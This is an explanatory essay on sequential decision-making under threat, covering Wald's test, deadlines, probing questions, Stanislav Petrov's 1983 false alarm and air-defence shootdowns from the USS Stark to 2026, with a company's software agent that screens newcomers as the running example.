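So far the company's software agent has either admitted each newcomer or cut it off, based on the evidence it already had. Often it could instead gather more evidence by watching for another hour, running another check or asking a question. But this may take up staff time, keep a customer waiting or give an attacker time to do damage.

### What a second look is worth

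Giving every newcomer a second test, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, lowers the company's average cost from 0.60 to 0.39 units per encounter. The second test is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.21 units per newcomer. But most of the saving comes from newcomers near the threshold.

| Score on the first look | Probability of hostility | Value of a second look |
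|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.07% | less than 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.30 |
| 0.27 (the cut-off) | 1% | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 6% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 37% | less than 0.01 |

A second look is useful only if it might change the decision. The software agent should admit a newcomer that first scored 3 only if it scores below about −2 the second time, which almost never happens.

If a second look costs 0.1, the agent should take one only at newcomers that scored between −0.46 and 1.78, about 64 per cent of them. The average cost, including the looks, is then 0.47, compared with 0.49 if everyone gets a second look. If a look costs 0.3, checking everyone raises the average cost compared with checking no one, but checking only those that scored between about 0 and 1 still lowers it. If a look of this quality costs more than 0.54, it is never worth taking.

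The expected harm from waiting can also depend on how likely the newcomer is to be hostile. Suppose newcomers stay connected during the second look, and an attacker would use that time to do 10 units of extra damage. Waiting then adds 0.1 units of expected damage for a newcomer with a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, and 0.6 units for one with a 6 per cent chance. Because 0.6 is far more than the 0.16 that another look is worth, the agent should cut off the second newcomer at once.

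### Wald's test

The general method for deciding when to stop gathering evidence dates from the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, the mathematician Abraham Wald solved a problem that Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis had encountered as analysts at a US government statistics group at Columbia University. Wald published the result, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Earlier tests fixed the number of observations in advance, which wastes observations when the first few are enough to decide, as TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* points out.

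Applied to hostility, the test works like this:

1. Start with the odds of hostility given by the base rate. For the company these are 2 to 98.
2. Take one observation and multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio.
3. If the odds have reached an upper boundary, treat the other agent as hostile. If they have reached a lower boundary, treat it as harmless.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Wald's own version tracks only the accumulated likelihood ratio and leaves the base rate to the choice of boundaries, but the two versions make the same decisions. If a tester wants particular error rates, good approximations for the boundaries on the likelihood ratio are

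upper boundary = (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate

lower boundary = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For error rates of 5 per cent each, these come to 19 and 1/19. Suppose the software agent watches a newcomer's requests, each of which is weak evidence with a d′ of 0.3. A fixed-length test would need about 120 requests for those error rates. Wald's test needs about 60 on average, though some newcomers will take much longer. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

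All this assumes that each observation brings independent evidence. An agent that rereads the same log ten times learns nothing new after the first reading, and if it multiplies the odds each time, it will become certain without good reason.

A judge who knows the costs can use them to set the boundaries instead. In QuantEcon's example, each error costs 25 and each look costs 1.25, and the best policy is to keep looking while the probability is in the band between 26 and 79 per cent. Doubling the cost of a look leads to earlier decisions and more mistakes. The band contains the ordinary threshold, which is 50 per cent when the errors cost the same and lower when a miss costs more than a false alarm. The next table gives the bands for the company if one more look is available at a cost of 0.1.

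| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Admit at once below | Cut off at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 71% |

When a miss is more harmful, both boundaries move down, so the agent responds sooner and takes longer to be reassured. A more harmful false alarm moves both up and, in the last row, also makes the band much wider, because another look now does little harm compared with either mistake. If the agent could look as often as it liked, all three bands would be somewhat wider.

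At the threshold, deciding at once has an expected cost of C_FA × C_M / (C_FA + C_M), which is 0.99 for the company. Even perfect evidence could save no more than that, so the agent should never take a look that costs 0.99 or more.

### Deadlines

Wald's boundaries stay fixed because nothing in his problem changes over time. But someone judging hostility often faces a deadline without knowing exactly when it will come, as an air-defence crew does when an aircraft approaches.

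*Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, by Frazier and Yu, derives the best policy for a judge who knows only how likely the deadline is to fall at each moment. The penalty is 1 unit for a wrong answer, a small amount for each moment of waiting, and at least half a unit for missing the deadline. Under the best policy, the judge starts with boundaries far apart and brings them closer together until they meet. The longer the judge has waited without reaching the deadline, the more likely it is to come in the next moment, so each further look is riskier but no more informative.

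In the simulations, the boundaries narrowed earlier when the average deadline was shorter or when the judge was less sure of it. A higher penalty for missing the deadline also made them narrow earlier, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty. The proof holds only if the danger never falls over time. If an attack would come either in the first minute or not until the next day, the danger falls after the first minute, and a judge who has survived it can be patient again.

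Frazier and Yu gave both errors the same cost, so their boundaries meet at 50 per cent. With unequal costs, the boundaries would meet at the ordinary threshold. When the software agent runs out of time, it should cut off a newcomer that has a 2 per cent chance of being hostile, even if it would have looked again with an hour left.

Their model also applies the same penalty for a missed deadline whichever hypothesis is true. If the deadline is the attack itself, only a judge who faces an attacker incurs that penalty. Time without an attack is then also evidence that the newcomer is not hostile. If half of all attackers strike within an hour, a quiet hour halves the odds that the newcomer is hostile.

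People may not lower their boundaries much during a decision. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) cites a 2015 study in which constant boundaries described most participants better than falling ones. The paper suggests that people who have to decide very quickly may not have time to lower their boundaries. In its own experiment, the best boundary was constant for most of each trial and fell only near the end, so someone who kept it constant would have lost little until then.

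### Pairing a fast judge with a slow one

A judge can also respond at once to strong signs and leave doubtful ones to a slower process. *Mammalian choices* (Trimmer, Houston and colleagues, 2008) models an animal with two systems for detecting predators. The fast system decides immediately from a single signal, such as a snapping twig, using an ordinary cut-off. The slow system accumulates evidence as in Wald's test but has only an upper boundary. The animal flees when the evidence reaches that boundary and otherwise keeps feeding and watching. In the model, if a predator is present, the animal's chance of survival falls exponentially with the time it takes to flee.

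When predators were rare, the two systems together did better than either alone, even if neither was adjusted for the other. They did best when both were. The fast system should then have a higher cut-off than it would alone, because the slow one can deal with borderline cases. The slow system should start from a lower probability of danger, because the fast one will already have reacted to many predators. At the company, for example, about 1 in 270 of the newcomers that pass the first test is an attacker, so a slower check on them should start from that figure rather than 1 in 50.

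Giving the slow system the fast system's exact signal, rather than only the fact that it hadn't reacted, barely improved performance. A poor fast system could make the pair perform worse than the slow system alone if its cut-off was not adjusted.

As predators became more common, the fast system made more of the decisions. Trimmer and colleagues connect this to a brain-imaging study in which activity shifted from the front of the cortex to an older region of the midbrain as a threat grew. That fits the model, but a closer threat also leaves less time to think, which could produce the same shift. The model also favors the fast system by assuming that its decisions take no time.

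How the two checks are combined determines which error they reduce. In the detector for Claude Code described earlier, the slow check reviews what the fast one flags, which removes false alarms but adds misses. In the animal, the slow system monitors the cases that the fast one let through, so it catches some of the fast one's misses but adds false alarms.

### Questions, warnings and partial responses

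A judge can test how the other agent responds instead of waiting for evidence to turn up. A guard can call out to a stranger, a ship can warn an approaching boat to change course, and the company can ask a newcomer to identify itself. Temporarily limiting the newcomer's requests can also provide evidence, since an ordinary customer will probably put up with the limit while an attacker may look for a way round it. The limit also makes waiting less risky by restricting what an attacker can do in the meantime.

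*On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) considers a decision-maker who chooses among probes with uncertain costs, aiming to find the truth at the lowest expected total cost while keeping errors within a limit. The decision-maker can also abandon a probe partway, but then gets no answer and cannot recover the cost already incurred. If a probe's cost becomes known only when its answer arrives, being able to abandon probes does not reduce the expected total cost.

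A probe is useful only if hostile and harmless agents respond to it differently. The table shows the chance that a newcomer is hostile after the company has asked it a question, starting from a chance of 1 per cent.

| | Harmless agents that answer correctly | Attackers that answer correctly | Chance of hostility after a correct answer | Chance of hostility after silence or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
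| The question works | 95% | 20% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Attackers know the answer | 95% | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless agents often don't hear it | 60% | 20% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Both problems at once | 60% | 95% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The question is worthless if an attacker can imitate the harmless answer. The company may be worse off for asking, because it will feel reassured without reason. Silence is ambiguous if harmless newcomers often miss the question, perhaps because they use another channel or don't understand the language. A company relying on the first row would then estimate a 14 per cent chance of hostility when the real figure was 2 per cent. In the last row, a correct answer is slightly suspicious, since a prepared attacker replies more reliably than an ordinary visitor.

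The judge can reduce the first problem by asking for something hard to fake, such as a credential that a third party will confirm. It can reduce the second by checking that the question arrived before drawing conclusions from the silence. Another drawback of a warning is that a real attacker learns it has been noticed.

There is little direct evidence on whether language-model agents ask or investigate before acting on a suspicion. Dong and colleagues (2026) studied missing information instead, but two of the four outside tests they used concern the choice to seek more information. QuestBench tests whether a model can tell if it already has enough information to answer a question. In When2Call, a model can call a tool, ask the user, say that it cannot answer, or answer directly. Models that were better at telling when a physical tool would help also tended to do better on both tests.

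That is mildly encouraging, but none of these tests includes a possible attacker. The analysis of When2Call also counts asking a question as not calling the tool, so a model that asks a sensible question gets the same score as one that gives up. A direct test would penalize an agent for each question it asks about a suspicious stranger, and record whether it asked mostly in doubtful cases and whether the answers changed what it did.

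### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker near Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

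By his own account, Petrov came closer to dismissing the alert than to waiting for confirmation, although the story is often told as a decision to wait. He told David Hoffman, for The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), that he concluded the reports were false less than five minutes after the alert began. He could not yet be sure he was right. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled phoning army headquarters to report a malfunction, and said another 23 minutes went by before he knew nothing had happened.

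Petrov told The Washington Post that the decision was partly a guess. His briefings had led him to expect a massive first strike, and "they don't start it with only five missiles". This was good evidence of a false alarm, since a fault is much more likely than a real attack to produce a report of five launches. He also knew that the satellite system had been rushed into service. Ground radar showed nothing either, but that was weaker evidence than it sounds, because radar could not see beyond the horizon and would have detected real missiles some minutes later than the satellites. In 2013 he added that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which seemed suspiciously smooth. He gave both interviews long after the event, so he may have remembered his reasoning as neater than it was.

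Later accounts differ on what Petrov did and what depended on it. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77* says he did not report the alarm to his superiors. But Petrov said he reported it as a false alarm, and he told The Washington Post that the system had already alerted the general staff automatically. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on Hoffman's later book, also describes the automatic alert and says Petrov had ten minutes to decide.

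According to the 2013 BBC article, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. He told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of that warning. He said the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, and the order to fire would have come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage in contradicting a computer system that the Soviet military was very proud of.

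Petrov's choice is easier to defend if Podvig is right that the Soviet system would have kept looking for more evidence whatever Petrov said. Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds at 50-50. If he meant the odds that the attack was real, then calling it false made sense only if wrongly confirming an attack would have been at least as bad as wrongly dismissing one. The Soviet retaliatory force was designed to fire after the first explosions, so if he had wrongly dismissed an attack, the leadership would have lost some minutes of warning but could still have struck back. Wrongly confirming one would have brought a nervous leadership closer to starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

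## Air defences that shot down civilian and friendly aircraft

Petrov could call the alarm false knowing that a launch also depended on other people and other sensors. The crew of a warship or missile battery often has no such check on its judgement, and may have only a few minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

When an air defence crew shoots down a civilian or friendly aircraft, an investigator can ask whether the crew would still have fired if it had read its evidence correctly. If not, the misreading caused the error, and better sensitivity (d′) would have helped. If so, the crew either misjudged how common attackers were or used a threshold for firing that did not suit the costs. Official inquiries don't use these terms, so sorting their findings this way takes some interpretation.

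### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Thirty-seven sailors died, and the ship did not fire a shot.

According to the investigation report released by the U.S. Navy (2018), the crew of the *Stark* had identified the approaching aircraft as an Iraqi Mirage, a type that could fire Exocet missiles from about 38 nautical miles away. Another American ship kept reporting that it was flying the usual pattern for an attack on shipping. Months earlier, briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Iraqi jets had flown similar missions on 13 and 14 May, and twice that morning, without harming an American ship. The tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defence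 from its control room, assumed that this jet would also fly "benignly" by, and his team prepared to write a routine report about it.

At about 9.02 p.m. a radar operator told the officer that the jet would pass within 4 miles of the ship. A minute later, when the jet was 43 miles away, the operator asked to send the standard radio warning, but the officer told him to wait. At 9.05 the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the control room noticed. The officer saw the turn at 9.07, as the pilot was launching his first missile. The first radio warning went out at 9.08, and both missiles hit at 9.09. The sailor who operated the ship's last-ditch gun had left his post, and the captain had gone to his cabin.

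The Navy blacked out the investigators' opinions before releasing the report, but their findings of fact suggest that the officer put the base rate of attacks close to zero. Better sensors would have helped little, because the radar tracked the jet all the way in. The rules of engagement, which define when a crew may use force, already allowed the crew to act. They stated that the United States did not intend to absorb a first attack, and they directed captains to take graduated steps if an aircraft ignored radio calls.

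Most of those steps took little effort and so needed little evidence, but the officer waited for strong evidence before taking them. Suppose only 1 flight in 1,000 of this kind would end in an attack that killed 37 people. The expected loss would be 0.037 lives per flight, which would not justify firing a missile but would easily justify making a radio call and putting a sailor at the gun.

The *Stark*'s crew missed a real threat, but the Iraqi pilot who attacked them may have been acting on a false alarm. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported Iraq's claim that he was sure his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq regarded every ship as hostile. American officials replied that the frigate was 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone, and the Navy's investigators put the distance at 20.

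### The change of rules

President Reagan ordered a higher state of alert the next day. The White House statement, in the Reagan Library's *May 18, 1987* (1987), announced that American forces would fire on Iranian or Iraqi aircraft whose flight pattern indicated hostile intent, unless the aircraft gave adequate notice of their intentions. Revised rules of engagement followed, which an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes as a clarification. They emphasised that commanders did not have to be shot at before acting and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships and crews.

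The change to the written rules was small, since captains could already fire first in self-defence, but they could infer from it which error their superiors now feared more. It also changed how they could interpret a pilot's silence. In September 1987 the United States reissued a notice asking pilots over the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies and identify themselves when called, and warning that those who did not might be at risk. As with the company's question to newcomers, silence would be good evidence of hostility only if harmless pilots reliably heard the calls.

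### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas for Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. It uses the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven-minute flight.

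The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. They were in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a battle in April.

A crew could easily have misjudged the base rate from the previous month's encounters. American ships had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. An officer could reasonably conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was probably military, though not necessarily hostile. The Iranian air force had made its last confirmed attack on shipping on 2 February, so none of those 125 encounters led to a confirmed attack. With no attacks in 125 encounters, one can be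 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 2.4 per cent of such aircraft would attack on an ordinary day. The rate was probably higher on 3 July because of the gun battle, but nobody knows by how much.

The aircraft's first label, before anyone called it an F-14, was "unidentified assumed hostile". That is a sensible reason to send a radio warning, but whether it can justify a missile depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose only lives count, and all count equally. If a missed attack would kill 37 people, as on the *Stark*, and shooting down an airliner would kill 290, firing saves lives on average only when the probability of an attack is above 290/327, or 89 per cent. If the attack would kill 400, roughly a cruiser's whole crew, that threshold falls to 42 per cent. Not every harmless aircraft is an airliner, and if half of them were fighters on patrol with two people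 aboard, the thresholds would be 80 and 27 per cent. A captain owes a special duty to his own crew, but to lower the 89 per cent threshold to 10 per cent, he would have to value each sailor as highly as about 70 passengers.

Captain Will Rogers later listed more than a dozen reasons for deciding that the aircraft was hostile. The table compares some of the main ones with Fogarty's findings.

| What Rogers believed | What the investigation found |
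|---|---|
| It was sending an F-14's identification code | The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas |
| It was descending | It climbed all the way |
| It ignored radio warnings | The pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency |
| It was not flying like an airliner | It was about 3 nautical miles off the centre of an air corridor 20 miles wide |
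| It was heading for his ship | By then the ship was one mile from the centre line of that corridor |

The first two beliefs were false. The other three were partly true, but an airliner on that route could easily have produced the same signs, so their likelihood ratios were not far above 1. The flight was also 27 minutes late, which made the printed timetable less useful.

The error over the identification code occurred because the device that read such codes did not follow the aircraft. An operator selected the aircraft as it took off, but the device stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds and seems to have picked up a signal from there.

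The reported descent is harder to explain. The ship's radar showed the airliner climbing through 12,000 feet while a petty officer repeatedly called out that it was coming down. Three others supported him, though Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted they may not have reached that view on their own. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning the petty officer was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously changed the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out ranges that others took for altitudes.

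*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history command, gives another explanation. The airliner first had the track number 4474. The computers then gave it a new number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got accurately described the American jet, which was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty's inquiry found no sign that two aircraft had carried the airliner's number at once. Yet its timeline shows that an operator called up track 4474 two minutes before the shooting and found an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, when it was about 380. Cox's explanation fits these remembered speeds well, whatever caused the reports of a descent.

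Rogers learned of the aircraft about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, but he spent most of that time dealing with the speedboats. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held fire until the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

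### Whether Rogers was right to fire

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no disciplinary action against anyone. Crowe defended the decision more strongly, arguing that none of the crew's errors had been critical. An attacker, he said, could send a civilian code or hide in an air corridor, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles. Even if the crew had not labelled the aircraft an F-14, it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have been obliged to treat it the same way. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner take off and fly into a gunfight.

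If his defence is right and correct information would not have saved Flight 655, the *Vincennes* would have shot down any airliner that left Bandar Abbas late that morning, flew normally down the corridor and failed to answer. The fault would lie in the threshold or the assumed base rate, and the crew's mistakes would hardly matter.

Others in the same file disagreed. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his ship's computer. On their view, the fault lay mainly in how people passed on the evidence, since the radar was right. Their view seems more convincing. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft, so he was evidently still weighing the evidence. But the burden of proof was on the aircraft throughout, and Crowe wrote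 that Rogers had every right to suspect it "until proved otherwise".

Crowe's first public account also contained errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares it with Fogarty's findings on the aircraft's speed, altitude, route and transponder signals. Crowe was wrong on all four, and the errors don't appear random, because each made the airliner look more like an attacker.

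The critics also consider what Rogers did before the last few minutes. According to Cox, he had a reputation for handling his ship aggressively, and had crossed into Iranian waters in pursuit of the speedboats, against standing orders. The boats had fired a short burst near his helicopter, probably as a warning. The admiral who allowed Rogers to open fire on them did not know where Rogers was. Some fellow officers believed that Rogers had caused his own predicament. If they were right, he was partly responsible for the shortage of time, and judging only the final minute leaves that out.

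Commander David Carlson, of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, correctly judged the aircraft harmless. He had pointed his missile radar at it, and it did not react. This should alarm a fighter pilot, but an airliner has no equipment to detect it. The aircraft was also climbing and gave off no sign of an F-14's radar. Carlson did not share his conclusion because he assumed the *Vincennes* had better information. The *Vincennes* had also pointed its missile radar at the aircraft, and one of its officers thought the aircraft then veered towards an American ship.

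Carlson's judgment doesn't prove that Rogers should have reached the same one. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Carlson also took into account that the aircraft would not pass close to his own ship. He was in less danger than Rogers if he was wrong, and he was not directing a gun battle.

Fogarty recommended keeping the rules of engagement as they were. Most of his proposals concerned evidence, such as showing altitude on the ship's large screens, wording radio warnings so that a pilot could tell they were meant for him, and training crews with target drones that fly like airliners. He also listed the thought of the *Stark* among the human factors in the decision. It is therefore plausible that the *Stark* crew's missed threat helped cause the later false alarm, but we can't tell from two incidents how much the new rules contributed.

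The U.S. Naval Institute article compares the *Vincennes* shootdown with a 1939 incident in which British Spitfire pilots shot down Hurricanes from their own air force. The pilots expected German fighters and mistook the Hurricanes for them, even at close range.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Patriot has to stop missiles that arrive too fast for people to deliberate much, so its computer classifies targets automatically. It classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

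The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The crew therefore had wrong information and added little judgement of their own. On the *Vincennes*, the computer had the right altitude but the crew got it wrong, so neither more nor less automation would have prevented both accidents.

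The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also pointed to the base rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot batteries, which created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. With that many chances, even a tiny false-alarm rate will lead to shootdowns. Any detector that screens for something rare has a similar problem with false alarms. The board wanted operators to have more control.

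### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner a few minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Its air defences were expecting retaliation, but Tehran's airspace was still open to airliners.

Iran's civil aviation authority blamed the shootdown on a mobile launcher whose crew had not realigned it after moving it. Its bearings were wrong by about 105 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator reported the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the permission his procedures required. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

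Like the noise in the company's scores, the misalignment is a fault in the evidence, but it shifts every bearing by the same amount. A crew can therefore discover it by checking the bearing of any aircraft whose position is already known. Several airliners had left the same airport earlier that morning, and they too should have appeared in the wrong place, exposing the error before Flight 752 took off.

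Canada, many of whose citizens and residents were aboard, published its own forensic report in June 2021. Its investigators found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown. But they criticised Iran's account as misleading and superficial, because Iran gave little evidence for its explanation and said too little about senior officials' decisions. The investigators had no access to the launcher or its crew, so they could not check the misalignment independently.

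Even if Iran's explanation is correct, it covers only part of the failure. The requirement to get permission to fire was meant to stop a lone operator from acting on a bad reading, and it failed when he ignored it. Closing the airspace would have been a stronger safeguard, because an operator who made the same mistake would have had no airliner to shoot down.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second friendly aircraft. Nobody was seriously hurt. The Navy was trying to intercept missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement at the time, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026).

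The Navy released its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes. The cruiser had too few chances to train with the rest of the carrier's group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

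None of these causes is a threshold. A cruiser escorting a carrier often has friendly jets around it, so its crew almost certainly knows that most nearby aircraft are harmless. The first two causes would make it harder to tell a returning jet from an incoming missile, which lowers sensitivity. The third removes a check on the first person's judgment. Something similar happened on the *Vincennes*, where an officer stood up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the matter went no further.

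The near miss of a second aircraft also matters because a crew that is wrong about where its own side's aircraft are may misjudge every one of them, and a second "hostile" contact will then seem to confirm the first. The summary does not include how long the *Gettysburg*'s crew had to decide or what their displays showed, so we can't tell from it whether they should have waited.

### The losses of 2026

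Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). This does not establish what the Kuwaiti crews saw or believed when they fired.

On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, in its first public explanation, US Central Command made a preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang (2026), *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The command added that Iranian forces had just launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. An unnamed official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, but Slayton wrote that it was unclear whether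 anything had hit it directly. The full investigation is continuing.

The Pentagon has said it will now use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new phrase could mean that a pilot mistook the F-16 for an enemy, which would be a false alarm, or that a missile aimed at a real Iranian drone homed in on the wrong aircraft. Until investigators establish which happened, the loss is not evidence about anyone's threshold for judging an aircraft hostile.

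### What the cases have in common, and what they leave out

| Case | What the crew expected | Evidence | Time to decide | Response | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | A harmless fly-past | Correct identity and track, but nobody noticed the final turn | Under 5 minutes from the turn to the first hit | Radio warnings, too late | Assumed base rate too low; threshold for cheap precautions too high |
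| *Vincennes*, 1988 | An Iranian air attack | Wrong code, false report of a descent, silence | Under 4 minutes | Two missiles, 290 dead | Evidence, with a default label that put the burden of proof on the aircraft |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Missile attacks | Computer classified the jet as a missile | About 1 minute | Missile, two dead | Evidence, and too much trust in automation |
| Flight 752, 2020 | American retaliation | Bearings wrong by about 105 degrees, on Iran's account | 10 seconds, on Iran's account | Two missiles, 176 dead | Evidence; the operator also fired without permission |
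| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Houthi missiles | Friendly jets misidentified | Not in the Navy's summary | One jet lost, another nearly hit | Evidence and teamwork |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Three jets lost | Not established |
| F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 | Further Iranian attacks, probably | Not established | Not established | One jet lost | Under investigation |

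In most of these cases the crew was expecting an attack, and in several a real one had just taken place. The table can't show whether air-defence crews are too quick to fire, because it includes only mistaken shootdowns. Cases in which a crew correctly held its fire are much less well recorded, since they leave no wreckage and usually lead to no inquiry.

These documents also briefly mention cases of restraint. The day before the *Vincennes* fired, another American cruiser warned off two Iranian aircraft, and both turned away. In 1981, on the first day of an exercise off Libya, American pilots made about 30 interceptions against more than 100 Libyan fighters and held their fire each time, although the U.S. Naval Institute article describes every fighter as showing hostile intent.

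The false-alarm rate also depends on the number of harmless aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic centre near the Gulf in one week of July 1988, or about 92,000 a year at that rate. One airliner shot down among so many is a very low false-alarm rate, although most of those flights were high up and easy to recognise. A low rate can still be too high when each error kills hundreds of people.

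Some false alarms also go unrecognised. When a crew shoots down an airliner or a friendly jet, the mistake becomes clear once somebody identifies the wreckage. If the crew shoots down an enemy fighter that was only on patrol, the incident will probably be recorded as a success, because nobody can establish what the pilot meant to do. In January 1989 American pilots shot down two Libyan fighters that had repeatedly turned towards them. The Libyan pilots may have been planning to attack, or they may only have been testing the Americans.

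The missing cases could make crews look more trigger-happy than they are, if restraint went unrecorded, or more accurate, if false alarms were hidden. The recorded cases therefore can't show that thresholds were too low overall. Showing that would require a record of every encounter, including what each crew believed and how close it came to firing. The count of 150 challenges in the month before Flight 655 helps, but it covers only one month and leaves out the harm that a warning alone can do. On 8 June 1988 an American frigate challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot obeyed the order to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

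## When both sides fear being attacked first

The pilot of Flight 655 would have flown the same route whatever threshold Captain Rogers used for firing. But a rival that is also afraid has a reason to shoot first if it knows that the judge is quick to shoot. The base rate of attack then depends partly on the judge's own threshold, so the judge can't treat that rate as fixed when calculating the threshold.

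Preemption is attacking first because one expects to be attacked. An agent that preempts intends harm, so it counts as hostile, even though it would have been harmless if it had felt safe.

### How fear raises the base rate

Suppose a share h of agents will attack whatever they expect others to do. The rest attack only out of fear, and more of them do so when strangers seem more dangerous. Let q be the chance that a stranger attacks, and suppose everyone estimates it correctly. If a share s × q of the fearful agents strike first, then

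q = h + (1 − h) × s × q

The danger appears on both sides of the equation because it is partly its own cause. Solving for q gives

q = h / (1 − (1 − h) × s)

With h at 2 per cent, as at the company, the results are:

| s | Chance that a stranger attacks (q) | Share of attackers who would have attacked anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 3% |
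| 1 | 100% | 2% |

When s is 0.9, the original 2 per cent frighten enough of the others to bring the total to 3.8 per cent. The higher total frightens more agents, which brings it to 5.3 per cent, and so on. Each increase is 88 per cent as large as the one before, so the total levels off at 17 per cent. When s is 1, the increases shrink so slowly that the total eventually reaches 100 per cent. This would happen even if only one agent in a million were hostile at first, but it would take far longer.

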